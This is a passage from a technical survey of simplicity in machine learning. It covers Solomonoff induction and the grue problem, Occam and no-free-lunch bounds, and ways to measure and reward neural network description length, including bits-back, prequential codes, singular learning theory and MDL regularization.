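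A defender can answer that the weights cannot be chosen entirely freely, because they add up to at most 1. Fewer than a thousand hypotheses can each have a weight above 1/1,000, and nearly all of an infinite list must have less. Every mixture therefore favours some hypotheses over most others, but the favoured ones can be any hypotheses. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity, because the matching code gives short codewords to the hypotheses that the prior favours.

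The weights affect how soon the predictor succeeds, since it makes fewer errors on sources with larger weights. Favouring short programs therefore helps it succeed sooner if the actual source has a short program. The convergence theorem gives no reason to believe that it has one, which is a claim about the world.

### Green, grue and the choice of machine

Whether a source has a short program also depends on the reference machine. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth contrasts "natural" machines, on which a string of 0s is simpler than some 0s followed by 1s, with "gruesome" machines, on which the reverse holds. The word "gruesome" refers to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2031, or if it is blue and not observed before then. All emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green"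 and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions for emeralds first observed from 2031 on. "Grue" seems more complex than "green" only to someone whose language already has a word for green.

Suppose that the green law takes 10 bits on a natural machine and the grue law takes 110, and that a gruesome machine swaps these lengths. The invariance theorem limits such differences to a constant, but a constant of 100 bits is a factor of about 10³⁰ in weight. Both laws predict the same observations until 2031, so no earlier observation can change this factor. After a million green emeralds, the natural machine still gives the green law about 10³⁰ times the weight of the grue law, and the gruesome machine does the reverse. A different gruesome machine could do the same for any later date.

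The usual reply, which Rathmanner and Hutter also discuss, is that the disagreement disappears in the long run. Each universal prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then implies that, once two such priors are rescaled into proper probabilities, their predictions almost surely merge as data accumulate. Green emeralds seen in 2031 would soon refute the grue law on either machine. Neth grants this for the sake of argument, but notes that the problem remains in the short run, which is when people make all their forecasts.

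One can avoid choosing a machine by asserting only what holds for all of them, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) does with its theory's predictions. This is consistent, but it says very little about the next observation, because a universal prior can distribute its probability over sequences of any given finite length in any way. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof of this by Leike and Hutter.

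Another way is to find an independent reason to call some machines natural. According to Neth, Rathmanner and Hutter explored this idea without reaching a conclusion. Universality alone can't be that reason. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a lemma by Leike and Hutter that mixing a universal prior with another prior that a computer can approximate from below gives a universal prior again. One could give 99.9% of the weight to a prior that expects blue emeralds in 2031 and 0.1% to Solomonoff's, and the mixture would still converge on every computable source.

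### Convergence or computability

Defenders of Solomonoff's method have a separate answer to the objection that nobody can compute it, which is that a computer can approximate it. Neth argues that they cannot use this answer together with the appeal to convergence:

1. An approximation that someone can actually use is a computable probability distribution over sequences.
2. By Putnam's argument, every such distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
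3. Two approximations can exclude different sequences.
4. The theorem about merging predictions requires that neither prior rules out anything the other allows, so it may not apply to the approximations.

For example, one predictor might treat each digit as the toss of a fair coin, and a second might give half its weight to the fair coin and half to "0s for ever". If the data consist only of 0s, the second predictor's probability for another 0 is above 0.999 after ten digits, while the first predictor's stays at 0.5. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) which implies that such disagreement can arise more generally. If one prior allows something that another excludes, the first prior must give some probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

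Defenders of Solomonoff's method could restrict themselves to approximations that exclude the same sequences. They would then be assuming more about the world than its computability, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They could also say that their real prior is the uncomputable one and that the approximation is a tool for reporting it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have such a prior, because the agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable one.

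The dilemma matters only to people who want a universal or objective prior. Subjective Bayesians, who use a prior to express personal assumptions, never expected everyone to agree in the end.

Sterkenburg raises a different problem with treating Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal to approximate. For any predictor that runs on a computer, someone can design a universal machine that, within a given time limit, runs only that predictor. The predictor then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's method for that machine, so we learn nothing about a learning method by calling it an approximation of the ideal.

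The ideal is no more informative as advice. It doesn't determine which of the infinitely many universal priors to approximate, or which of two approximations will do better on the data at hand. Every approximation also fails on some computable source, so it lacks the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. He finds it more useful to ask what a particular learner assumes and which data those assumptions suit.

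This seems right about approximation alone, but some computable relatives of Solomonoff's method are not arbitrary, because they have guarantees of their own. For instance, the speed prior of Filan and colleagues provably makes few errors on any sequence that a short and fast program generates. The justification for using it is that theorem and the belief that the data came from such a program, not its resemblance to Solomonoff's prior.

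### Length relative to what one already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity has no absolute meaning, but they defend Solomonoff's method. They propose measuring a program's length relative to all the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title. Similarly, a predictor is accessible to a learner if a short instruction is enough to find or build it.

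Formally, the reference machine gets a second input tape, q, that holds everything the learner has access to. M^q is the universal prior for a machine with this tape. Suppose a rival predictor has the complete code p, which includes any data stored in it. On any data x, the number of extra bits that M^q needs compared with the rival is at most

log₂ (M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)) + c,

where M^(p,q) is the prior for a learner that has both p and q, and c depends only on the reference machine. The logarithm is the number of bits that having p would save in describing x, so it measures what the rival's code reveals about the data beyond what q already reveals.

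A rival whose code contains a thousand of the random digits in x can be ahead by about a thousand bits. A billion random digits unrelated to x would gain it almost nothing, although a bound based on the length of its code would allow it an advantage of a billion bits. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data, even with random digits. A rival can therefore be far ahead only if it contained information about the data that the learner lacked.

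This makes the choice of machine less arbitrary. If a learner has access to a better programming language, q contains it, and a program needs only a short pointer to use it. It also gives a reason to expect green emeralds, since our books and software describe colours in terms that don't depend on the date. That reason is relative to our language and records, though, and a community with only grue-like words and records could apply the same theorem and expect blue emeralds.

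Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative can predict substantially better than M^q, not that M^q will predict accurately. Their result supports making full use of what one already knows, which is different from claiming that the truth is likely to have a short description. M^q is still uncomputable. The theorem assumes unlimited computing time, and they set aside the trade-off between time and data, so it cannot be used to rank two learners that someone could actually run. Sterkenburg's objection to approximation as an ideal still stands.

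### Few short rules, so few lucky fits

The counting argument requires no ideal predictor. Suppose each example has one of two labels, and a worthless rule gets each label right with probability 1/2. It fits twenty independent examples with a probability of about one in a million. A prefix code has at most 1,024 codewords of 10 bits or fewer, so the chance that at least one worthless rule this short fits all twenty examples is below 0.1%. But the code could have about a billion codewords of 30 bits. If all of these encoded worthless rules, about a thousand would fit by luck.

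The same counting argument works for any number of examples. A code fixed in advance almost never shortens a sequence of coin tosses by more than 20 bits, so a rule that compresses the labels by that much is very unlikely to be worthless. Anselm Blumer and colleagues made an argument of this kind in their 1987 paper *Occam's Razor*.

Useful rules usually make some mistakes, so a practical version has to allow for them. Let E(h) be the true error of a rule h, which is the probability that it mislabels a new case, and let Ê(h) be its training error, the share of the n examples that it mislabels. The argument assumes that the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. For a single rule chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives

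P(E(h) − Ê(h) > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

A learner chooses its rule after seeing the examples, so it needs a limit that holds for all rules at once. Fix a prefix code in which the rule h has a codeword of l(h) bits. Let δ be the total probability of failure that one will accept, and allot each rule the share δ · 2^(−l(h)). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives each rule its own allowance:

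ε(h) = √((l(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The probability that at least one rule exceeds its allowance is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a step called the union bound. This sum is at most δ times the sum of all the 2^(−l(h)), which by the Kraft inequality is at most 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

E(h) ≤ Ê(h) + ε(h).

This is the Occam bound. At 95% confidence, the allowed gap between training error and true error is:

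| Length of the rule | Gap with 10,000 examples | Gap with 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 100 bits | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.19 |

A tighter limit on the true error is possible if a rule fits every example, because a rule with true error ε fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−nε). With 10,000 examples, the limit is then 0.007 for a 100-bit rule and 0.07 for a 1,000-bit rule.

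The bound also shows how much better a longer rule must fit the data to justify its length. Suppose a 100-bit rule has a training error of 0.10 and a 1,000-bit rule has one of 0.02. With 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees a true error of at most 0.16 for the shorter rule and 0.21 for the longer one, so the shorter rule is safer. With 100,000 examples, the limits fall to 0.12 and 0.08, and the longer rule is safer. Minimising the bound differs from minimising the length of a two-part code, and the difference matters when some labels are wrong.

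### Any code will do, if it comes first

The derivation uses only the lengths of the codewords and the fact that someone fixed them before seeing the examples, so it doesn't depend on what the codewords stand for. If one shuffled the codewords among the rules, the bound would still hold, but different rules would get the tightest guarantees. A rule with a million arbitrary constants could have a 1-bit codeword. If its training error were 0.05, its true error would be at most 0.064, with the same 95% confidence as for any other rule.

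That guarantee is legitimate because whoever fixed the code risked wasting half of the Kraft budget on a rule that fitted badly.

Someone who chooses the code after seeing the examples takes no such risk. A table that stores the 10,000 examples with their labels and guesses at random on anything else has zero training error. If we then gave it the codeword 1, the formula would put its true error below 0.014, but that error would be close to 0.5 unless new cases often repeated old ones.

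A well-chosen code therefore helps a learner as much as simplicity does. Someone designing a medical test could give short codewords to rules about age and blood pressure and long ones to rules about the spelling of a patient's surname. If the illness does depend on age and blood pressure, a rule that fits will have a short codeword and a tight guarantee. The guarantee is tight because the designer used medical knowledge to decide how many bits each rule would take.

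### No free lunch

The Occam bound limits the gap between training error and true error, but it doesn't guarantee that a short rule with low training error exists. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner can expect such a rule without assuming something about the data.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose a learner knows that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). There are 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, that agree with these observations. Each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly one nineteenth of them, so a learner that treats them all as equally likely can't do better than chance.

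Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19, also fits, and it gives f(0) = 9. Class size alone does not favour the straight line. There are 361 straight lines and 130,321 cubics, but this cubic also belongs to a class of only 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. That class looks contrived because its first two terms were taken from a function built to fit the data, yet someone who had fixed it in advance could defend it as well as the class of straight lines.

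Experience with earlier problems can't show which assumptions to make, because learning which assumptions work is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures that each compute one of these functions, with all functions equally common. Each day the creatures receive a number, and only those whose function returns that same number survive. Surviving 4, 8 and 11 teaches the population nothing about 0. If 0 comes next, one in nineteen of the remaining creatures survives, as on the first day.

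The theorems are consistent with the Occam bound. Suppose a coin toss decides each of 10,000 labels. Every rule then has a true error of 0.5, so with 95% confidence every rule of 100 bits or fewer has a training error of at least 0.44, and the learner can see from this that it has failed. There are 2^10,000 ways to label the examples, and rules this short can fit at most 2^100 of them exactly. If all labellings were equally likely, a learner would almost never find a short rule that fitted.

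Real data are evidently more structured than most possible functions. In a 2024 paper that Ebtekar and colleagues quote, Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real datasets share a low-complexity structure with the models people use, so one class of models can work in many fields. On this view, an average over all possible functions is irrelevant, because nearly all of them look like noise and rarely occur in practice.

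Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this, but they ask what the complexity is relative to. They add that an argument from past success leads back to the problem of learning from earlier tasks. Both sides seem to be right, but they address different questions. Goldblum and colleagues explain why learners succeed in a world like ours. Such an explanation may rely on facts learned from experience, but the same explanation can't justify learning from experience to someone who doubts it.

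A learner with a particular task doesn't need to settle this dispute. It can fix a code, look for a short rule and use the training error to check whether one fits. But it still has to assume that new cases will come from the same source as the examples. Sterkenburg (2026) remarks in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that this assumption already works as a kind of principle that nature is uniform.

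### Simplicity as a means to a guarantee

Even if neither Solomonoff's theory nor counting shows that the truth is simple, there may still be a reason to prefer simplicity. Sterkenburg (2023), in an earlier paper with the same main title, gives a reason that applies to classes of rules rather than individual rules. Suppose a learner picks the rule with the lowest training error in some class. If the class has a finite VC dimension, then with enough examples the chosen rule will probably be almost as good as the best rule in the class, whatever the source of the data. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for all sources. Someone who wants this guarantee therefore has a reason to express their assumptions in a simple class.

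The guarantee is relative to the class of rules the learner can choose from. In an example that Sterkenburg borrows, an underwater camera photographs passing fish, and a learner must pick out the sea bass by size and brightness. If the learner can only use a straight line to separate sea bass from other fish, and sea bass are mostly medium-sized while the other species are smaller or larger, no line will work well. The learner would reliably find the best line, but it would still be a bad rule. What one knows about the fish therefore limits how simple the class should be.

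The 2026 paper extends the argument to learners that minimise training error plus a penalty for the richness of the class, a method Vapnik called structural risk minimisation. Choosing a rule by the Occam bound is a version of this method with code length as the penalty.

Sterkenburg's justification relies on a second benefit of simple classes, which is that the training error is informative. If every rule in a class has a training error close to its true error, the learner can recognize a class that doesn't suit the data by its high training error and move on to a richer one. In a class that can fit anything, a rule's low training error is no evidence that it will predict well. A learner can prefer simplicity for this reason without believing that the truth is simple or valuing simplicity for its own sake.

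This reason is limited because a confidence of 95% describes the procedure before anyone draws the examples. It does not imply that the particular rule the learner ends up with has a 95% chance of meeting its bound. Sterkenburg acknowledges that this inference takes a further step and does not supply that step, but still accepts such guarantees as a justification.

The theory also has difficulty explaining why large neural networks predict well, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. Under the Occam bound, a network whose weights take up 16 billion bits would need about 550 billion labelled examples to reduce the allowed gap to 0.1. Networks of this size often predict well after far fewer examples, so the bound can explain their success only if they have descriptions much shorter than a list of their weights.

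## How can a neural network's description length be measured and rewarded?

Several codes can describe a neural network, and the resulting descriptions can differ in length by a factor of thousands, even for networks that predict equally well. Large networks compress their training data when described with the shortest codes, although a plain list of their weights is far longer than the data. Rewarding short descriptions during training is harder than measuring them, though it has worked for very small networks. For a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, standard training failed to find a solution as simple as one that researchers had built by hand.

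### Why full precision overstates complexity

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through many weighted sums, and computers commonly store each weight as a 32-bit number. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine a sender who must send image labels to a receiver who already has the images. The CIFAR-10 dataset, for example, has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, so listing the labels takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. Sending a million weights takes 32 million bits, nearly 200 times as many, and the sender must still send the labels.

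Most of those bits barely affect the predictions. The last digits of a weight can often change without noticeably changing any output, much like the last digits of the coin's bias, which 1,000 tosses justified stating to only about 5 bits.

Many different lists of weights also compute exactly the same function. Reordering a layer's hidden units, which calculate intermediate values between input and output, doesn't change the function as long as their weights move with them. A layer with 1,000 hidden units has 1000! possible orders, so about 8,500 bits of its list of weights specify an order that has no effect on the function.

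Engineers compress networks for use on phones by removing some weights and rounding the rest, but the examples Blier and Ollivier collected still took more bits to send than the labels. Chunyuan Li and colleagues got shorter descriptions with a less practical method. They started from random weights and let training move them only along a small number of random directions. A short seed generates the starting weights and the directions, so the sender only has to send the seed and how far to move along each direction.

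On MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 290 such numbers were enough for 90% accuracy. At 32 bits each, they take 9,280 bits, while the labels take 199,000. The sender also has to correct the network's mistakes. If the network mislabelled a tenth of the training images, the corrections would take roughly 47,000 bits, and the total would still be less than a third of the length of the labels.

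### Noisy weights

Giving each weight only the precision it needs can also shorten the description. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) introduced a way to adjust this precision during training.

Hinton and van Camp began with a cruder code that encodes every weight to the same fine precision and assumes that weights are normally distributed around zero. The length of a weight w is then a constant plus a term proportional to w². Minimising the total description length therefore means minimising the network's errors plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. This is weight decay, also called an L2 penalty, which was already a standard remedy for overfitting. They argued that this code wastes bits, because some weights can be very imprecise without affecting the predictions.

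Their method replaces each weight with a normal distribution Q, and training adjusts both its mean and its spread. With a wider spread, the weight takes fewer bits to describe, but the outputs become less accurate, so the data take more bits.

A noisy weight might seem to need a longer description, since it has a mean and a spread. Hinton and van Camp's "bits back" argument shows why it doesn't:

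1. The sender and receiver agree on a distribution P for the weights in advance.
2. The sender uses some random bits to draw a precise value from Q, and states this value in the code that matches P.
3. The sender conveys the errors that the network makes with these precise weights, so the receiver can reconstruct the data.
4. The receiver runs the same training on the data, obtains Q, and works out which random bits the sender used.

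The receiver has now obtained the random bits as well as the data, so they don't count towards the description of the network. If P and Q are normal distributions with means μ_P and μ_Q and standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, the expected net length of the weight in bits is

log₂(σ_P/σ_Q) + (σ_Q² − σ_P² + (μ_Q − μ_P)²) / (2σ_P² ln 2).

Suppose P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a weight has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Stating a value to twenty binary places takes 21.5 bits on average, but the receiver recovers 18.7 random bits, so the weight takes a net 2.8 bits. If the weight's standard deviation were 0.001, it would take 9.4 bits. A weight with the same distribution as P takes no bits.

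Hinton and van Camp also let P change during training. P was a mixture of five normal distributions, so weights that formed clusters took few bits to describe. They did not count the few bits needed to describe the mixture itself.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The network had 521 weights but only 105 training examples, each with 128 measurements. On 420 other peptides, its squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. This ratio was 0.967 for the same network without any penalty and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay. The advantage over weight decay was small, and they called their results preliminary.

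Training failed when the objective included the full description length of the weights from the start. The weights quickly became equal, and the network gave the same prediction for every peptide. Hinton and van Camp avoided this by including only 5% of the length at first and raising the share in steps to 100%.

However, the useless network still had the shortest total description of all the networks they found. With so few examples, the better network's predictions saved fewer bits than its weights took to describe. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for either MDL or their way of describing the weights. The method predicted well only because the search stopped at a network that did not minimise the description length.

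### Prequential codes for deep networks

Blier and Ollivier applied the noisy-weight code, now usually called a variational code, to deeper networks. They compared it with a prequential code in which they retrained the network only after each block of labels. They encoded the first block with equal probabilities for the ten classes. The sender and receiver share a random seed so that they train identical networks.

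| Code | Bits for MNIST | Test accuracy | Bits for CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without a network | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | Over 8.6 million | 98.4% | Over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Pruned or rounded weights | Over 400,000 | 98.4% | Over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

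The lengths in the second and third rows leave out the labels, so the true totals are higher. For the variational code on MNIST, Blier and Ollivier's text gives 24,100 bits and an accuracy of 95.5%, which differs from their table. With either figure, the prequential code is less than a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST, and it is about half as long on CIFAR-10.

This result was unexpected because variational training directly minimises the length of the variational code, while the networks in the prequential code were trained in the usual way. Changing the prior made little difference, and Blier and Ollivier left the cause of the result open. The optimisation may have stopped too early, or independent noise on each weight may poorly describe which combinations of weights work well. Even the code from an exact Bayesian mixture might be longer than the prequential code.

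The receiver of a prequential code must already have the architecture and the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, the best code used data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images. Such choices bring knowledge about photographs into the code. This is legitimate if the choices are made in advance, and choosing the best of five networks afterwards adds only log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Still, researchers had spent years designing networks with the help of these two datasets, so the code was probably not entirely independent of the data.

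Large networks also encode the first labels inefficiently. After 1,000 images, the best CIFAR-10 network used fewer bits for each new label than a code that gives every class equal probability, but its total code length stayed above that code's until about 5,000 images. Blier and Ollivier shortened the code further by switching between models as the data accumulated.

They also tested random labels for the MNIST images, which leave nothing to learn. Ordinary training can fit these labels with a network that has three hidden layers of 200 units. When they minimised the variational length instead, the weights ended up containing no information and the total length was no shorter than a list of the labels, so a low training error alone does not show compression. With the true labels, the total was much shorter, and about half of it described the weights.

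The prequential code also gives an estimate of the final network's description length. Blier and Ollivier take the prequential total and subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the trained network. The difference measures how much information the weights contain about the labels. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* argues that this difference should not be negative with any reasonable training procedure, because the final network was trained on all the data and should fit it at least as well as the earlier networks.

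*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) instead takes the area between the curve of prequential losses and its final level, as Finzi and colleagues do when they estimate epiplexity. This can give a different answer if the network memorises noise. Suppose the first 1,000 labels take 2,000 bits and the next 9,000 take 0.3 bits each, for a total of 4,700. If the curve has levelled off at 0.3 bits, the area above that level is 4,700 − (10,000 × 0.3) = 1,700 bits. But if the final network has memorised all 10,000 labels, it needs almost no bits for them, and subtracting those bits from the total leaves about 4,700. The area counts only what helps to predict new labels, whereas the subtraction also counts the memorised noise.

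### The learning coefficient

BIC would have predicted a much longer code. Its penalty of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter is 7.8 bits for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, so a network with a million weights would take 7.8 million bits, 47 times as many as the labels take. Blier and Ollivier note that this formula relies on several assumptions that deep networks usually violate. One is that different parameters give different predictions. Reordering a network's hidden units, or changing the incoming weights of a unit whose output the network doesn't use, changes the parameters but not the predictions.

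Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers such models. It shows that with enough data, the code length of a Bayesian mixture over the weights is approximately

bits for the data under the best weights + λ log₂ n,

where λ is the learning coefficient. In a regular model with k parameters, λ is k/2, which gives the BIC penalty. In a neural network it can be much smaller.

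The coefficient λ depends on how many settings of the weights are nearly as good as the best. The share of the prior on settings whose extra loss is below ε falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. With n examples, an extra loss of about 1/n per example is too small to matter, so selecting a good enough setting takes about λ log₂ n bits.

Suppose a single weight w can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, its best value is 0, and there are a million examples. If the extra loss is w², the weight must lie within 0.001 of zero. That is 0.1% of the range, so specifying the weight takes 10 bits, and λ is 1/2. If the extra loss is w⁴, the weight only has to lie within about 0.032 of zero, which takes 5 bits, and λ is 1/4.

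Suppose a hidden unit has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, and affects the output only through their product ab. If the data don't require this unit, the extra loss is a²b², so either weight can be large as long as the other is small enough. About 0.8% of all pairs are good enough, so the two weights take 7 bits together, compared with about 20 for two ordinary weights. Most of the saving comes from the learning coefficient, which is 1/2 instead of 1, and the rest comes from a smaller logarithmic correction.

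The coefficient therefore depends on the source of the data as well as the network, because the source determines which units are needed. It also reflects tolerance of errors, not only the number of useful parameters. Suppose a universal machine occasionally misreads a symbol of its program. A symbol can add up to 1/2 to λ, but it adds at most 1/3 if the program still gives the right output after any single misreading of that symbol. A Bayesian learner may therefore favour a program that tolerates errors over one of the same length that doesn't.

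These results describe a Bayesian mixture over all settings of the weights. Ordinary training instead follows a path to one setting, and researchers do not understand well how far the same preferences apply in that case.

### Weights as fractions

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) rewarded short descriptions directly by minimising the length of a two-part code for small recurrent networks. These networks read a string one symbol at a time and keep an internal state. The first part of the code describes the number and type of units, their connections and their weights. The second part encodes the training strings using the network's predictions of each next symbol.

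One way to measure a network's description length is to encode each weight as a fraction, with a sign, a numerator and a denominator. The weight 0.1 (1/10) then has a shorter code than 0.02234 (1117/50,000). An L2 penalty favours 0.02234 instead, because the square of 0.1 is about twenty times the square of 0.02234.

Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, points out that a single small weight with enough digits could store the whole of *War and Peace*, much as the one parameter in Boué's function stores a dataset. An L2 penalty, or an L1 penalty on the weight's absolute size, would still be small, however much text the weight stored.

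Abudy and colleagues compared the penalties on six artificial languages. One language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as [] or [()]. To follow its rules, a network has to remember which kinds of bracket are still open and in what order. For each language, they had a network that predicted the next symbol with the correct probabilities.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights. The fraction code is unsuitable because a tiny change in a weight, such as from 1/10 to 1001/10,000, can make the fraction much longer. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps those that score better. They added the correct network to an initial population of random ones and ran the search for up to 25,000 generations.

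The results for the two kinds of brackets were:

| Penalty | Bits for the network | Bits for the training strings | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct network at the start | 579 | 2,122 | 0.0% |
| MDL | 327 | 2,130 | 2.0% |
| L1 | 1,629 | 2,010 | 16.1% |
| L2 | 2,248 | 1,997 | 21.3% |
| None, with a size limit | 1,757 | 1,993 | 12.5% |

The test gap is how much longer the code for the test strings is under the network's probabilities than under the true ones. The network chosen with the L2 penalty had learned accidental features of the sample. It encoded the training strings in 125 fewer bits than the correct network did, but took 1,669 more bits to describe.

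The search did not keep the correct network under MDL either. It found one that was 252 bits shorter and needed only 9 more bits to describe the training strings. The new network therefore had a shorter total under the two-part code, but it predicted slightly worse. In a second experiment, the search could change only the weights, not the architecture. With MDL it found a 490-bit network with a test gap of 0.0%, and with the L2 penalty it found a 1,426-bit network with a gap of 11.2%. On this sample, the 490-bit network's total is about 150 bits longer than the 327-bit network's, but its better predictions should make up the difference with enough data.

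The 21.3% gap should not be taken too literally. The network gave probability zero to some symbols that did occur, which would make the gap infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, so each such symbol counted as about 33 bits. A different replacement would have changed the percentage, but the network would still have ruled out valid strings. On some easier languages, the penalties gave much closer results. For strings of a's, then b's, then c's in equal numbers, the gap was 0.0% with MDL and 0.1% with L1.

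Abudy and colleagues also took networks that were already correct for three languages and trained them with gradient descent, without the MDL penalty. Training moved the networks away from the correct solution with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or none. This is evidence that the correct solutions did not minimise these objectives, but they used only one penalty coefficient, 1, and Hinton and van Camp had needed to tune theirs carefully to get good results from weight decay. The trained networks also took thousands of bits to encode with the fraction code, partly because gradient descent produces weights with many decimal places. Some of those digits may not have affected the predictions, so encoding the weights at full precision may again have overstated the networks' complexity.

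Abudy's September 2025 thesis reports the same figures as the paper. They come from very small networks and a single random seed, and the search had the advantage of starting with a correct network. An earlier MDL search by Nur Lan and colleagues learned several artificial languages but not the one with two kinds of brackets. Abudy and colleagues attribute that failure to the limits of the search. The test strings for that language had at most ten symbols, so the results don't show how the networks handle deep nesting. The training strings contained no errors, so the experiments don't test whether MDL helps when some data are wrong.

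### A code for every regularity

The fraction code gives 1/10 a short description, but it describes each weight separately. If a million different weights followed a simple formula, the code would still list them all. Any fixed code of this kind leaves some patterns in the weights uncompressed, so a learner that minimises description length under that code may miss the corresponding patterns in the data.

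Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, looked for a description length that misses no pattern a program can express. Suppose the receiver has the inputs X and the sender wants to convey the labels Y. The ideal two-part length is

min over f of (K(f) − log₂ P(Y | X, f)),

where f is a function that gives probabilities for the labels and K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code universal if its shortest description is never longer than that of any other two-part code by more than a constant that doesn't depend on the data.

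A single transformer cannot achieve this, because it has a fixed number of layers and can read only a limited amount of text at once. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a series of ever larger transformers. They prove that this series has codes whose shortest descriptions approach the ideal, up to a constant, as the limits on time and memory increase.

The proof uses the same idea as the invariance theorem. Some of the transformer's weights form an interpreter, which simulates a universal machine step by step. Other weights supply a program as a sequence of symbols placed before the input. The number of layers grows with the program's running time, and the length of the sequence grows with the memory it uses. Under the prior, the weights that represent a program z have a code length equal to the length of z.

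Many different codes can satisfy this guarantee, because the constant may be large compared with the description of a real dataset, and the code only has to give a short description to one transformer for each function. Simulating a universal machine wastes a transformer's ability to calculate in parallel. Shaw and colleagues treat the simulation mainly as a worst case, and recommend flexible priors that could assign shorter descriptions to networks that work in other ways.

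The ideal code is not smooth, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Shaw and colleagues constructed a smooth alternative from noisy weights and an adaptive mixture of normal distributions, both of which Hinton and van Camp had used. They proved that this version can also be optimal in the limit, but the guarantee applies only to its shortest description, which training still has to find.

### When small weights mean a short program

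Musat (2026) proved in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that under certain conditions an ordinary weight penalty measures program length. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and gain one memory position at each step. With no limit on the number of steps, they can run any program. The theorem requires every weight to be a whole multiple of a fixed number δ and no larger than a fixed maximum.

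For a function f, consider all the networks of this kind that compute it. Add up |w|^p over the weights of each, where p is 1 for an L1 penalty and 2 for an L2 penalty. The smallest possible sum, divided by δ^p, grows like

K(f) / log₂ K(f).

More precisely, the ratio of the two quantities tends to 1 as K(f) increases.

The sum cannot be much smaller, because a small sum would give a short program for f. Each nonzero weight contributes at least δ^p, so if the sum is Nδ^p, the network has at most N nonzero weights. A program can simulate the network from a list of these weights and their positions. Once the unused units are removed, each position takes about log₂ N bits, and the values together take at most a constant times N bits. The program therefore has about N log₂ N bits, so K(f) can't be much larger than that.

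For the other direction, Musat stores a program in a square table of weights, each either 0 or δ, and another part of the network reads the table and runs the program. If the table is large enough, the position of each nonzero weight can encode nearly log₂ K(f) bits, so about K(f)/log₂ K(f) nonzero weights are enough.

The ratio approaches 1 very slowly in this construction. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but the formula for the table gives about 375,000 nonzero weights. Even at 10¹² bits, it gives more than twice K/log₂ K. The theorem is therefore impractical for calculating a network's complexity from the size of its weights.

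Musat's theorem is consistent with the failures that Abudy and colleagues observed because it assumes fixed precision. Their weights were fractions that could have any number of digits, so a small weight could hold a lot of information and still receive almost no penalty. With fixed precision, each weight can take only a limited number of values. A network can still store *War and Peace* by spreading it over many weights, as Abudy notes, but each nonzero weight adds at least δ^p to the sum.

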